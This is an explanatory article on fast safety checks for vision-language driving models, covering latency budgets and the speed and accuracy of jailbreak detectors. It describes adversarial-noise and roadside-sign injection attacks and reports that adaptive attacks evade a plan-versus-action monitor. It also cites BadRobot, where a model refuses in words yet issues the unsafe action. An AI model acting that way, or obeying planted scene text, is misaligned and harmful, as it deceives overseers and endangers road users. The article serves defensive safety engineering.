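# Safety checks that run the model only once: protecting autonomous driving and other real-time systems

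## What a safety check does in a car driven by a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. For example, it can answer a question about who has right of way in a photograph of a junction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to produce actions as well, such as a path for a car or a movement for a robot arm. Researchers and car suppliers now build both into driving systems. They hope these models will handle rare situations better than earlier systems, which learned to map camera images straight to steering, and that training on language will let the models take instructions and give reasons.

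The driving model is the VLM or VLA whose output the vehicle acts on. A safety check assesses, moment by moment, whether that output is reliable enough to act on. If the check finds that it isn't, the vehicle switches to a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing down or pulling over. The check has to finish within the latency budget (the longest time the system may take from sensing to acting), and many published defences are too slow for that.

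### From camera frames to a path

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the design in one formula, $a = H(F(x))$. The input $x$ contains images (typically from six to eight cameras around the car), a text instruction, and the car's state, such as its speed and steering angle. Some systems add laser-scanner data. $F$ is the VLM. Inside it, a vision encoder turns each image into a list of vectors, a bridge network converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes pictures and words together. The action head, $H$, turns the result into an action $a$.

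Vision-language models for driving produce actions in different ways. DriveGPT4, a research model, writes its actions as text. LMDrive uses a small network that computes numbers without producing text first. Other output networks score a list of candidate paths and pick the best, or start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path. The action may be a phrase ("turn left"), a series of waypoints the car should reach at set moments, or values for steering, throttle and brake.

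Hu and colleagues also distinguish two architectures. In an end-to-end VLA, the model outputs the path. In a dual system such as DriveVLM, a slow VLM supplies guidance and a faster conventional planner computes the path. A dual system gives a safety check a readable intermediate decision to inspect, and its planner can enforce physical limits. An end-to-end VLA may go from pixels to waypoints without producing any text to inspect.

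### Queries, tokens and forward passes

A forward pass is one run of an input through a network. A language model produces one token (a word or a fragment of a word) per pass, then adds that token to its input and runs again. A query is one complete request to the driving model, including the full answer, so it takes about as many passes as the answer has tokens.

A small count with invented but plausible numbers shows the scale. Suppose the driving model writes 150 words of reasoning before it gives a path. English runs to about four tokens for every three words, which makes 200 tokens. The path has ten waypoints with two coordinates each, and every coordinate takes about five tokens with its punctuation, which makes another 100. One query therefore costs roughly 300 passes. A multi-query defence, which queries the model more than once per decision, usually on altered copies of the input,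 multiplies that figure: five copies cost 1,500 passes. (The passes are not equally heavy. The first one processes all the image data, and each later one adds a single token and reuses stored results.)

"Single-query" and "single-pass" are therefore very different claims. A defence that prompts a model once for a written judgement of whether the scene looks suspicious is single-query, but a 60-token reply takes about 60 forward passes. A single-pass check uses one forward pass and generates no answer. It either reads values that the driving model computes anyway or runs a separate network once, and it adds no query to the driving model.

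The gap between the two is smaller for some VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes some action heads that predict the action numerically in a single forward pass, and others that use flow matching and need several evaluations to turn noise into an action. Repeating a query to a single-pass model takes a few passes rather than hundreds, so the computation a multi-query defence needs depends heavily on the action head. Many of these models also predict a chunk of future actions at once, and the robot carries out the chunk before the model processes a new image. A check that runs once per chunk also processes no new images during that time.

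### Where a check can sit

The formula gives four positions for a check: before the model, inside it, beside it and after it.

A check can run before the model, on the input $x$. It may reject the input, mask text in the scene or rewrite an instruction. Defences that limit, rewrite or reject the model's input are called input restrictions. They are difficult to use in a car because the camera must keep supplying the model with images of the road.

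A check inside the model reads the intermediate values of $F$. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists several robot defences of this kind, including SAFE, which predicts task failures from a model's internal features. The signal is available before the model produces an action, and the extra computation can be small. But the builder needs access to the model's internals, which the vendor of a closed model may not give, and Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has firmly linked unusual internal values to unsafe movements.

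A check beside the model is a separate detector that receives the same input and can run at the same time. If it finishes before the model does, the car loses no time waiting for it. A check in this position can still need a lot of compute. For example, Guardian, another system in the same survey, uses a second VLM to look for planning and execution errors.

A check placed after the model examines the action $a$. Li, Yin and colleagues describe AEGIS, which computes the action closest to the VLA's proposal that stays inside a mathematically defined safe region. This is fast, and it works whatever went wrong earlier, provided that the safe region is right. If the system derives that region from a false picture of the scene, the check can approve a path through a pedestrian no component has detected.

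Research on attacks and research on defences concentrate on different positions. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and vehicles of this type and 61 records of defences, up to mid-August 2026. Half of the attacks (29) involve the cameras and other sensors. Only 20 of the defences cover that entry point, while 46 cover the interface where the model's output becomes an action. The most common defence therefore comes late in the chain, and it often relies on the perception that the most common attacks corrupt. A record can count under several headings, and Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure research attention, not danger.

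### Jailbreaks and perception attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a car, someone with access to the instruction channel might ask for something forbidden, such as driving along a pavement, in words that get the model to comply. A perception attack changes the scene, the image or the sensor so that the model sees something false, without anyone making a forbidden request. One common tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern designed to mislead a vision model when it is in view. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that jailbreaks elicit "unauthorized rather than misleading outputs".

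Researchers tend to group attacks on chatbots with attacks on driving models because the technique is often the same. An attacker can compute a faint pattern of noise and add it to an image to make a chatbot answer a forbidden question or a driving model overlook a car. Papers on both appear under "adversarial attacks on VLMs", and a defence tested against attacks on chatbots gets cited as protection for driving models.

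*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a perception attack called ADvLM. It adds the same noise to every frame of a driving sequence, tuned to keep working when the viewpoint shifts or the driver rephrases the instruction. The instructions are ordinary ones such as "turn left ahead", so a check that looks for harmful requests would find none. The model's wording may not reveal the attack either. ADvLM cut the combined score of DriveLM, a driving VLM, by up to 17 percent, but it damaged the quality of the model's language less than a standard attack did. Zhang and colleagues observe that this makes the manipulation harder for a driver to spot.

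Someone can also hold up a sign with an instruction on it, which the model reads correctly and then obeys. The passenger has given no forbidden instruction, and the camera image is accurate. Liu and colleagues call this a failure of authority, because the model treats roadside text as a command, and they distinguish it from both malicious user instructions and corrupted sensor data. Making the vision encoder more robust does not solve the problem, because the encoder already reads the sign correctly.

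### What the attacker knows, and how to count errors

Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and its gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the output in a chosen direction. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker knows part of the design, such as which vision encoder the model uses, and can prepare an attack on a similar model in the hope that it also works on the target. Ye and colleagues cite a test in which images prepared on other models made Google's Bard chatbot give wrong descriptions 22 percent of the time.

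An attacker can know how the model works without knowing how the safety check works. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past, and if nobody has tested a defence against such attacks, we don't know how strong it is.

That 22 percent is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal, so its meaning depends on how the goal is defined. Many jailbreak papers count a success whenever the model does not refuse. Liu and colleagues argue that an attack on a vehicle also requires the planner to turn the request into a plan and the vehicle to be able to carry it out, so counting only the model's acceptance overstates the physical risk. Counting replies can also understate the risk. Li, Yin and colleagues describe work on robots, named BadRobot, in which a model can refuse in words and still issue the unsafe action. A closed-loop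 test, in which the model's actions change what it sees next, as in a driving simulator, measures physical risk more closely than any count of replies.

The check can miss an attacked input or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Designers trade misses against false alarms by moving the alarm threshold, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

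A monitor that catches every attack of one kind can miss most attacks of another. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor that compares a VLA's written plan with its actions, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 10 percent of harmless inputs. The monitor caught every case in which the experimenters crudely swapped the objects named in the text, but only 1.3 percent of cases when the text attack was fully adaptive. It caught between 19 and 38 percent of attacks that used image noise computed from the model's gradients, depending on the strength of the noise. A 10 percent false-alarm rate is also far too high for the road, because a car that makes ten decisions a second would get about one false alarm every second in ordinary traffic.

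### How far these models are in use in 2026

Researchers have built many driving VLAs. *Language2Drive* (2026), a paper on whether driving VLAs follow instructions, cites OpenDriveVLA, AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive-1.0 among many others. Most published attacks and checks involve research models like these, general-purpose VLMs or robot-arm models, because outsiders can obtain them.

Companies have begun to publish large driving models as well. The chipmaker Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA with 32 billion parameters, and planned to release its weights in the summer of 2026, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. Nvidia intends carmakers to distil it by training smaller models on its outputs, and to run those smaller models in the car. A safety check's test results on the published model may therefore not hold for the model in the car. An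 attacker who downloads the published model also gets white-box access to a model closely related to the one in the car, which is a good starting point for designing an attack that works on both.

Use in cars on the road is the hardest to establish. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported in January on a plan for the Mercedes-Benz CLA to be the first car to use Alpamayo, as level 2 assistance, which requires a human driver to supervise throughout. The Chinese supplier DeepRoute.ai said in its press release *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) that its driving systems were in more than 250,000 production vehicles. That figure covers all of the company's systems, so it doesn't show how many cars run the 40-billion-parameter VLA, which is partly used to sort and label training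 data away from the road.

General-purpose chatbots are even further from being able to drive in traffic. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers connected leading language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them steer it around a cone course in a parking lot. The car moved in "short, deliberate lurches".

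## Working out how much time the check may take

A car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. Braking takes most of that distance, and the car covers the rest while its cameras, driving model, planner and safety check are still working. The designer therefore calculates the latency budget from these distances first, then determines whether the computer can meet it.

### From sight distance to milliseconds

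Let $D$ be the distance at which the system first recognizes a hazard, $v$ the car's speed and $b$ its deceleration under firm braking. Once the brakes act, the car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. The time available before that is

$$t = \frac{D - v^2/(2b)}{v}$$

The designer starts with $t$ and subtracts the actuator delay (the time the brakes or steering take to respond to a command) and the longest wait for the next camera frame. The remainder is the time available for one decision.

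A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with cameras that deliver 10 frames a second when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 22 m ahead. If the car decelerates at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, it needs 16.1 m to stop. That leaves 5.9 m, which the car covers in 0.43 s. The brakes take 0.2 s of that to respond, and if the pedestrian appears just after a frame, another 0.1 s passes before the next one. About 0.13 s remains, so each decision can take 100 ms with a small reserve.

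Several components share those 100 ms. A plausible division gives 15 ms to reading and preparing the images, 60 ms to the driving model, 10 ms to the planner that turns a path into steering and braking, and 15 ms to the check. A separate detector with its own processor can also run during the driving model's 60 ms, but a check on the finished path has only the 15 ms.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs 24.1 m to stop but has only 22 m, so no computer is fast enough and the car must drive more slowly past parked vans. The actuator delay also needs measuring on the actual vehicle. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) reports that in one run of the Toyota Corolla test on the cone course, the measured steering was still at about 1 percent two seconds into a command.

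*COLA* (2023), a study of delays in driverless cars, derives the permitted delay from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for the minimum distance a car should keep from others. This delay also depends on road conditions and on what other vehicles do. A designer who wants one fixed time budget for a given speed has to base it on the most demanding scene in which the car may drive at that speed.

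The car keeps moving during any delay:

| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 0.34 s | 4.7 m | 11.3 m |
| 2 s | 27.8 m | 66.7 m |

If the decision about the pedestrian took 0.34 s, the car would hit them at about 21 km/h. If it took 2 s, the car would hit them at the full 50 km/h, before the brakes had acted.

At 120 km/h the car travels further in each tenth of a second, but the time available for the check can still be longer because the view on a motorway is usually longer. With the same brakes, the car needs 92.6 m to stop. If the system recognizes a stationary lorry at 120 m, about 0.52 s remains for the decision after the same deductions. If it recognizes the lorry only at 100 m, no time remains. Each extra ten metres of detection range adds 0.3 s at this speed, far more than most reductions in computing time.

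### How old the image is when the car acts

Developers usually publish inference time, which runs from the moment the model receives prepared data to the moment it produces an output. The car waits longer than that. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured both on a full-size laboratory car. DriveVA, a model that plans from video, had an inference time of 1.03 s, but the median time from reading the camera to finishing the plan was 1.50 s. The difference went on converting, compressing and unpacking images, on passing the result along, and on waiting for a sampler that supplied a frame every half second. The car also keeps following one plan until the next arrives, so the image behind the plan in use was 2.26 s old at the median. At 50 km/h that is 31 m of road. (The test car was crawling at 5.4 km/h with a safety driver.)

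In a pipeline, each stage starts on a new frame as soon as it has passed on the previous one, so the frame rate alone may not show this delay. Suppose that image processing, the driving model and the check each take 100 ms on their own processors. The car then gets ten checked decisions a second, but each is based on an image 300 ms old, and at 50 km/h the car travels 4.2 m in that time. Adding the check as a third stage makes each decision 100 ms later without reducing the number of decisions per second.

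The controller's response to a late output also matters. In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues imposed a 500 ms deadline on SimLingo, a VLA that needed longer, and held the last steering and speed command whenever a plan was late. The car collided on 80 to 90 percent of routes. In a separate test, they froze the camera image in bursts of up to 1 or 3 s while the model kept replanning with the car's current speed and position, and collision rates stayed close to normal. So a controller should track a path using fresh position data rather than repeat an old command. This offers only limited protection in the pedestrian case, because an image taken before the pedestrian stepped out doesn't show them.

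### The slowest decisions

Tail latency, the time taken by the slowest decisions, matters more than the average. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, which allows 100 ms for each. If 99 in every 100 take 86 ms and the other takes 500 ms, the average is 90 ms, which is within the budget. But the car misses its deadline about every ten seconds, and at 50 km/h it travels 6.9 m each time before the new decision arrives.

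*Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023), a survey, recommends reporting the 99.99th percentile alongside the mean. Only one decision in 10,000 takes longer than that. For the example car this still allows three or four late decisions an hour, so the car also needs a rule for what to do when one is late. Huang and colleagues used the 95th percentile to rule models out. One decision in twenty can take longer than that, or one every two seconds at ten decisions a second. This is a reasonable standard for choosing a model to try at low speed with a safety driver, but much too loose for a car in traffic.

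*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that closer and denser obstacles lengthened the perception delay of an older driving system built from separate software modules. Sight distances are also short on crowded streets, so the delay can grow when the car has less time to react.

Other software on the same computer makes the slowest runs slower. On the laboratory car, inference times for three of five models differed by more than 10 percent from those on the same type of processor in the laboratory, and under the car's standard load three of the five missed the 1.2 s deadline. A safety check that shares a processor with the driving model adds to that load, so the builder has to time the two together on the vehicle.

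### Why written reasoning makes the delay vary

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the first model in its Alpamayo family, breaks the delay down by stage. Encoding the images takes 3.4 ms, the first pass through the language model 16.5 ms and computing the path 8.8 ms, which comes to 29 ms. Before it computes the path, the model writes 40 tokens of reasoning. These take another 70 ms and bring the total to 99 ms. Each token costs 1.75 ms, so with $n$ tokens of reasoning the delay is roughly

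$$T(n) = 29 + 1.75\,n \ \text{ms}$$

At 80 tokens it would be 169 ms. A version that also wrote the path as text, in 127 tokens, took 312 ms.

The number of tokens depends on the scene. *FactorDrive*'s (2026) model reasons in more steps when the situation requires it. It averages 3.46 s per decision, and its developers attribute some of the variation to the length of the text. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists another VLA, AutoVLA, at 1.07 s in its fast mode and 10.5 s in its slow mode. An attacker can also try to make a model generate more text than necessary.

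A cap on the number of tokens gives this open-ended delay a known maximum. With a cap of 40, the Alpamayo-R1 figures give at most 99 ms, leaving aside interference from other software. But the model may reach the cap before it finishes reasoning. If a numerical action head computes the path, the car still gets a path, based on unfinished reasoning. If the model writes the path as text after its reasoning, the path may never appear, so the builder must reserve tokens for it within the cap. Either way, the builder needs to test how the car drives when the cap cuts the reasoning short, because its decisions may be worse.

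### Published latencies of driving models

Few published driving models come near 100 ms. *MindDrive* (2025) and *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which presents the GroundAct model, give times for their own models. In *FlashDrive* (2026), Li, Liang and colleagues timed Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, before and after speeding it up. Most of the figures below are average or median inference times, so the full delay in a car would be longer.

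| Driving model | Processor | Time per decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell (workstation) | 99 ms | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| ReCogDrive | RTX A6000 (workstation) | 513 ms | Huang and colleagues |
| MindDrive | A100 (data centre) | about 540 ms | *MindDrive* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 717 ms; 151 ms accelerated | Li, Liang and colleagues |
| GroundAct | A100 (data centre) | 1,100 ms | *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* |
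| AutoVLA | RTX A6000 (workstation) | 1,249 ms | Huang and colleagues |
| FactorDrive | H100 (data centre) | 3,460 ms | *FactorDrive* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor (embedded) | 3,770 ms; 944 ms accelerated | Li, Liang and colleagues |
| Curious-VLA | RTX A6000 (workstation) | 4,067 ms | Huang and colleagues |

Even the fastest entry, at 99 ms, would leave only 1 ms of the example car's 100 ms for the cameras, the planner and the check. That figure also seems hard to reproduce. Li, Liang and colleagues measured the published version of the same model at 704 ms, about seven times as long, on what appears to be the same type of processor. Each token took about 18 ms instead of 1.75 ms. Nvidia's experiments used two front cameras and models of several sizes, while the published version has 10 billion parameters and uses four cameras by default. These differences probably explain much of the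 gap.

*FlashDrive* speeds up the model by removing repeated work. Three of the four frames the model receives from each camera were also in the previous step's input, so the software stores their results and encodes only the new frame. A small helper model drafts the reasoning in blocks for the large model to verify. The action head reuses earlier results for four of its eight refinement steps, and the language model's weights are stored in fewer bits. In simulation, the share of runs with a collision fell from 0.19 to 0.15, so the shortcuts did no obvious harm. On the embedded computer, though, the accelerated model still takes more than nine times the example budget.

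Smaller driving networks without a language model are much faster. Huang and colleagues timed several at 63 to 85 ms. The best of these, DiffusionDrive, scored 88.1 out of 100 on a driving benchmark, against 91.2 for DriveVA, which took 947 ms on the same processor. When Huang and colleagues tested networks in their own car, DriveVA finished none of five trips along a 143 m route, while a small network called LTF finished all five. The test covered only one vehicle on a short route, but it suggests that a delay of about a second outweighs a gain of a few benchmark points.

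### Memory, power and the network

Onboard computers are slower partly because of their memory. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the minimum delay on a given processor by taking each block $o$ of the model and counting whichever takes longer, the arithmetic or the movement of data:

$$T = \sum_{o} \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}_o}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}_o}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

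For the rover's model, this gives a theoretical minimum of 108 ms on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, and 340 ms on AGX Thor, an embedded computer. Thor does slightly more arithmetic per second than the desktop card, but its memory delivers only 273 GB/s, compared with 1,792 GB/s. The model's measured median time on the desktop card was 225 ms, about twice the theoretical minimum, so 340 ms on Thor is optimistic.

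Slow memory affects text generation most, because the processor has to read all the language model's weights for every token. A model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB. Reading that at 273 GB/s takes 59 ms, so generating 16 tokens takes almost a second. Storing each weight in four bits cuts the time to about 15 ms per token, but a written safety verdict of 60 tokens would still take about 0.9 s. A check that needs only one pass avoids nearly all of this delay because it reads the weights only once.

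The check also has to fit in memory next to the driving model. Nvidia says the released version of Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters. The company's product page for the model family lists a peak memory use of 72,115 MiB (about 76 GB) with seven cameras, which is more than the 64 GB in its in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. Nvidia expects the first production cars with the smaller, distilled models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A check that relies on a second VLM would have to share the 64 GB with the distilled model.

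Power is another limit, so a builder can't simply add a workstation card for the check. The desktop card in the rover study is rated at 575 W and Thor at 130 W. The *Milestones* survey points out that storage and cooling also draw power, and that the computer usually needs extra cooling to stay within its working temperature.

Running a model in a data centre removes the memory limit but makes the car dependent on a network link. In the Corolla test, the commands reached the car through a phone hotspot. Ramabadran and colleagues list acting on outdated images as a common cause of failure, and in one development run the car moved 2.4 m while the model was still planning. The link adds to the model's delay and can drop out altogether, so the tail latency has no upper limit.

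The idea of a remote check is older than these models. In 2024, Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues used GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, to verify traffic signs from 7 m away (*A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks*). Each image took about 4.5 s, including network time. At 50 km/h, the car would have been 55 m past the sign when the answer arrived.

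### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Many designers let the VLM run slowly and give immediate control of the car to a faster system. DriveVLM, the dual system described earlier, works this way. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* proposes the same for GroundAct. The model's path reaches 6.4 s ahead, so it could produce a new one about once a second while a faster controller follows it. *AutoMoT* puts both speeds inside one model. Its reasoning part updates less often and stores its intermediate results, which its action part reads each time it produces a path. A decision takes 117 ms when both parts run and 37 ms when the action part uses stored results. *SV-WAM* (2026) instead runs the whole model within each 0.5 s planning cycle, using an H800 data-centre processor.

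The slow part's guidance is always old. If GroundAct takes 1.1 s and produces one path a second, a path can be based on an image that is 2.1 s old by the time the next path replaces it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 29 m in that time, which is more than the distance to the pedestrian in the example. The fast part therefore needs its own current view of the road and the authority to brake. It also needs its own check, which still has to finish in about 15 ms, but a check on the slow guidance can take several hundred milliseconds without delaying an emergency stop.

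Builders can't reliably add background planning to a model designed to run in step with the car. Huang and colleagues tried three programs that let existing models plan while the simulated car kept moving. Two failed before completing a route, and the third covered 7 percent of the route length and collided every time. Some delay is tolerable, however. On the real car, at speeds of up to 4 m/s (14 km/h), LTF finished its trips with one extra second of delay but failed with two. At 50 km/h, the car travels about three and a half times as far in the same time.

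### Drones, robot arms and work without a deadline

The same calculation gives very different time limits for other machines. A drone flying at 5 m/s that detects a branch 4 m ahead and can brake at 5 m/s² has 0.3 s before it must start braking, and it carries a smaller computer than a car. But a drone that can hover can stop in front of a gap and query its model five times before flying through. A robot arm can often wait as well. Huang and colleagues timed six models for robot arms at 27.5 to 385 ms, so five queries in a row take less than two seconds even with the slowest, and Ramabadran and colleagues cite experiments in which the robot waits during each query. An arm can't wait like this when it works next to a person or picks objects from a moving belt. Labelling recorded driving video, a task Nvidia offers Alpamayo 2 Super for, has no hard deadline, so ten queries per clip only take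 more computing time and money.

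## What repeated queries cost and what they buy

A single answer from a driving model doesn't show how easily a small change to the image would have altered it. Many multi-query defences test this by changing the input slightly, querying the model again and looking for disagreement. Others put the same question to several models, or have one model review its own answer.

### Altering the input and comparing the answers

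JailGuard, an early defence of this type, relies on attacks being fragile. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, argue that an attacker tunes the noise or wording so finely that a small change often breaks the attack, while a harmless question still gets much the same answer. The check has four steps:

1. It makes $N$ altered copies of the input, usually eight. It may flip, rotate, crop or mask an image. In a text it may insert or delete characters, swap synonyms, or translate the text into another language and back.
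2. It queries the model with every copy.
3. It turns each answer into a vector and computes the cosine similarity $S_{i,j}$ of every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
4. It divides each row of similarities by its sum, which gives a distribution $Q_i$ for each answer, and measures how far apart these distributions are with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

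JailGuard flags the input if any divergence $D_{i,j}$ reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4, a research VLM. Suppose the model answers three copies and two of the answers are identical. If the third answer has a similarity of 0.9 to them, the largest divergence is about 0.005 and the input passes. If the similarity is 0.2, the largest divergence is 1.14 and JailGuard flags the input. JailGuard also flags the input when the model refuses every copy, even though the answers agree.

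Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard was 82.9 percent accurate on images and 86.1 percent on text, across 11,000 inputs and 15 types of attack. Other groups got much worse results with it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, measured accuracy between 46 and 58 percent on test sets in which half the images were attacks, so guessing would score 50 percent. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, scored how well detectors rank attacks above harmless inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. JailGuard scored 0.48 overall, although it reached 0.80 on one of the three benchmarks.

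The settings may explain part of this, because JailGuard's developers advise retuning its thresholds for each model, and Huang and colleagues kept the recommended values. The guarded model also matters. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that JailGuard caught 94 percent of attacks with GPT-4V but only 32 percent with InstructBLIP, which has weaker safety training. The method works best when the model refuses a harmful request as soon as the attack breaks, because the refusal then stands out among the other answers, but a driving model has no reason to refuse an ordinary instruction such as turning left.

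In driving, JailGuard's changes can also produce disagreement on harmless scenes. Flipping a picture of a junction changes the correct answer from left to right, and cropping it may remove a pedestrian. A builder could use only mild changes, such as small shifts or a little noise, but attacks meant for the road already have to survive changes like these. The ADvLM attack, for example, keeps working when the viewpoint shifts, so the model may give the same wrong answer for all eight copies.

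### Asking several models, or asking for a second look

An ensemble sends the same input to several models and takes the majority answer or the most cautious one. Suppose three models each miss a pedestrian in 10 percent of attacked images. If they fail independently, at least two miss the pedestrian in 2.8 percent of the images, but if all three fail on the same images, the figure stays at 10 percent. Attacks do carry over from one model to another, as the images that misled Bard did, so a builder can't assume the lower figure.

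An ensemble run on separate processors takes only as long as its slowest member, but all the models have to fit in memory. Three models with ten billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, take up 60 of the 64 GB in Nvidia's in-car computer.

ECSO, from *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), queries the same model several times. The model answers and then judges whether its answer is unsafe. If it is, the model describes the image in words and answers again from the text alone. This helps because the language model's safety training works better on text than on images. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, ECSO improved safety by 37.6 percent on one benchmark of harmful image-and-text requests and by 71.3 percent on another.

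ECSO needs one extra query for a harmless input, to make the judgement. A flagged input also requires queries for the description and the new answer, so decisions take longest when something is wrong. In a car, the written description would also lose most of the geometry. For example, "A pedestrian is stepping out from behind a van" doesn't specify whether the pedestrian is 22 m or 40 m away. A model that has missed the pedestrian will probably also rate its own path as safe.

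### Cleaning or redrawing the image

Some defences process the image further and leave the driving model alone. CIDER, the detector that Xu and colleagues developed, uses an encoder to turn the request and the image into vectors $t$ and $i$. A denoiser then cleans the image in 350 steps, and after every 50 steps CIDER compares the cleaned image with the original. It flags the input if, at any of these points,

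$$\cos(t, i_{\text{original}}) - \cos(t, i_{\text{denoised}}) > \tau$$

CIDER relies on the idea that noise computed to make a model answer a harmful request carries some of the request's meaning. This noise moves the image closer to the text, and denoising moves it back. Xu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95 percent of clean images pass. With that setting, CIDER caught about 80 percent of attacks and added 1.02 s per input, regardless of the length of the model's answer.

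CIDER also lowered the guarded models' scores on ordinary tasks by about 30 percent. *VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that CIDER flagged only 6.7 percent of the inputs from the same benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. The two groups probably used different thresholds or implementations.

CIDER only works if the image contains noise it can remove. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on jailbreaks that present the harmful text as a picture, without pixel noise. No threshold gave any protection, and performance on harmless tasks fell by up to ten points. CIDER is also poorly suited to perception attacks on cars, because it looks for images that have moved towards a harmful request. There is no reason to expect noise that hides a car to move the image towards the words "turn left ahead".

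*MirrorCheck* (2024) is closer to what a car needs, because it checks for a mismatch between the image and the model's description of it. A text-to-image model generates a new image from the description, and MirrorCheck flags the original if the two images' vectors are too far apart. It can compare them with several image encoders, in case the attacker designed the noise to fool one of them.

MirrorCheck needs no further query if the driving model already writes a description of the scene, but a model that outputs only waypoints would need one. The comparison is also coarse, because an image generated from the words "a street with parked vans" will differ from the real street in hundreds of details, and a missing pedestrian 22 m away may change the vectors less than those details do.

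### What the checks cost in time

Suppose a defence makes $n$ copies and the computer can run $k$ of them together. If $t_k$ is the time for one such batch, the check takes

$$T = T_{\text{alter}} + \left\lceil \frac{n}{k} \right\rceil t_k + T_{\text{compare}}$$

The brackets round up because a partly full batch takes as long as a full one. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 ms per query, so running eight copies one after another takes 792 ms before the check compares any answers.

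Qi and colleagues timed four of these defences on two VLMs while testing their own small detector, which took 0.34 s. They also measured how many jailbreaks each defence missed on seven test sets and how many harmless inputs it flagged on four. The error rates below are for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| | Time, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 8.02 s | 3.86 s | | |
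| JailGuard | 291.48 s | 208.05 s | 20–72% | 4–11% |
| MirrorCheck | 3.19 s | 3.19 s | 15–30% | 8–11% |
| ECSO | 2.52 s | 1.83 s | 18–40% | 3–11% |
| CIDER | 1.42 s | 1.42 s | 37–61% | 2–7% |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 20 m while CIDER runs and about 4 km while JailGuard runs. The error rates come from attacks on chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how well these defences would catch a perception attack. At ten decisions a second, even the lowest false-alarm rate, 2 percent, would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), an earlier comparison of defences, found none that worked on every model it tested.

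The JailGuard time in the table should be read with caution, because other groups measured far shorter times. Huang and colleagues report that their own detector, NEARSIDE, takes 0.14 s on LLaVA and is 40 times faster than the best existing method. Since JailGuard was their baseline, this implies that JailGuard took about 5.6 s. The table's time is 52 times as long. Even the slowest of the three methods they timed against NEARSIDE took only about 47 s. Xu and colleagues measured 53.21 s for JailGuard on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where a plain answer took 6.39 s.

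The measurement by Xu and colleagues is the easiest to explain. Eight answers at 6.39 s each take 51 s, so the copies almost certainly ran one after another. On all five models they timed, the total time was between 8 and 9 times that of a single answer.

Huang and colleagues also used eight copies, but they ran the models on one A40 data-centre card with vLLM, a program that can process many requests together. They don't report the length of the answers or the size of the LLaVA model, so this estimate is only a plausibility check. The A40 reads 696 GB/s from memory, and a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB, so each token takes about 20 ms. Eight answers of 280 tokens would therefore take roughly 5.6 s if the card generated them together, and 45 s one after another. Batching alone could account for most of the gap between 5.6 s and 53 s. Shorter answers would have a similar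 effect.

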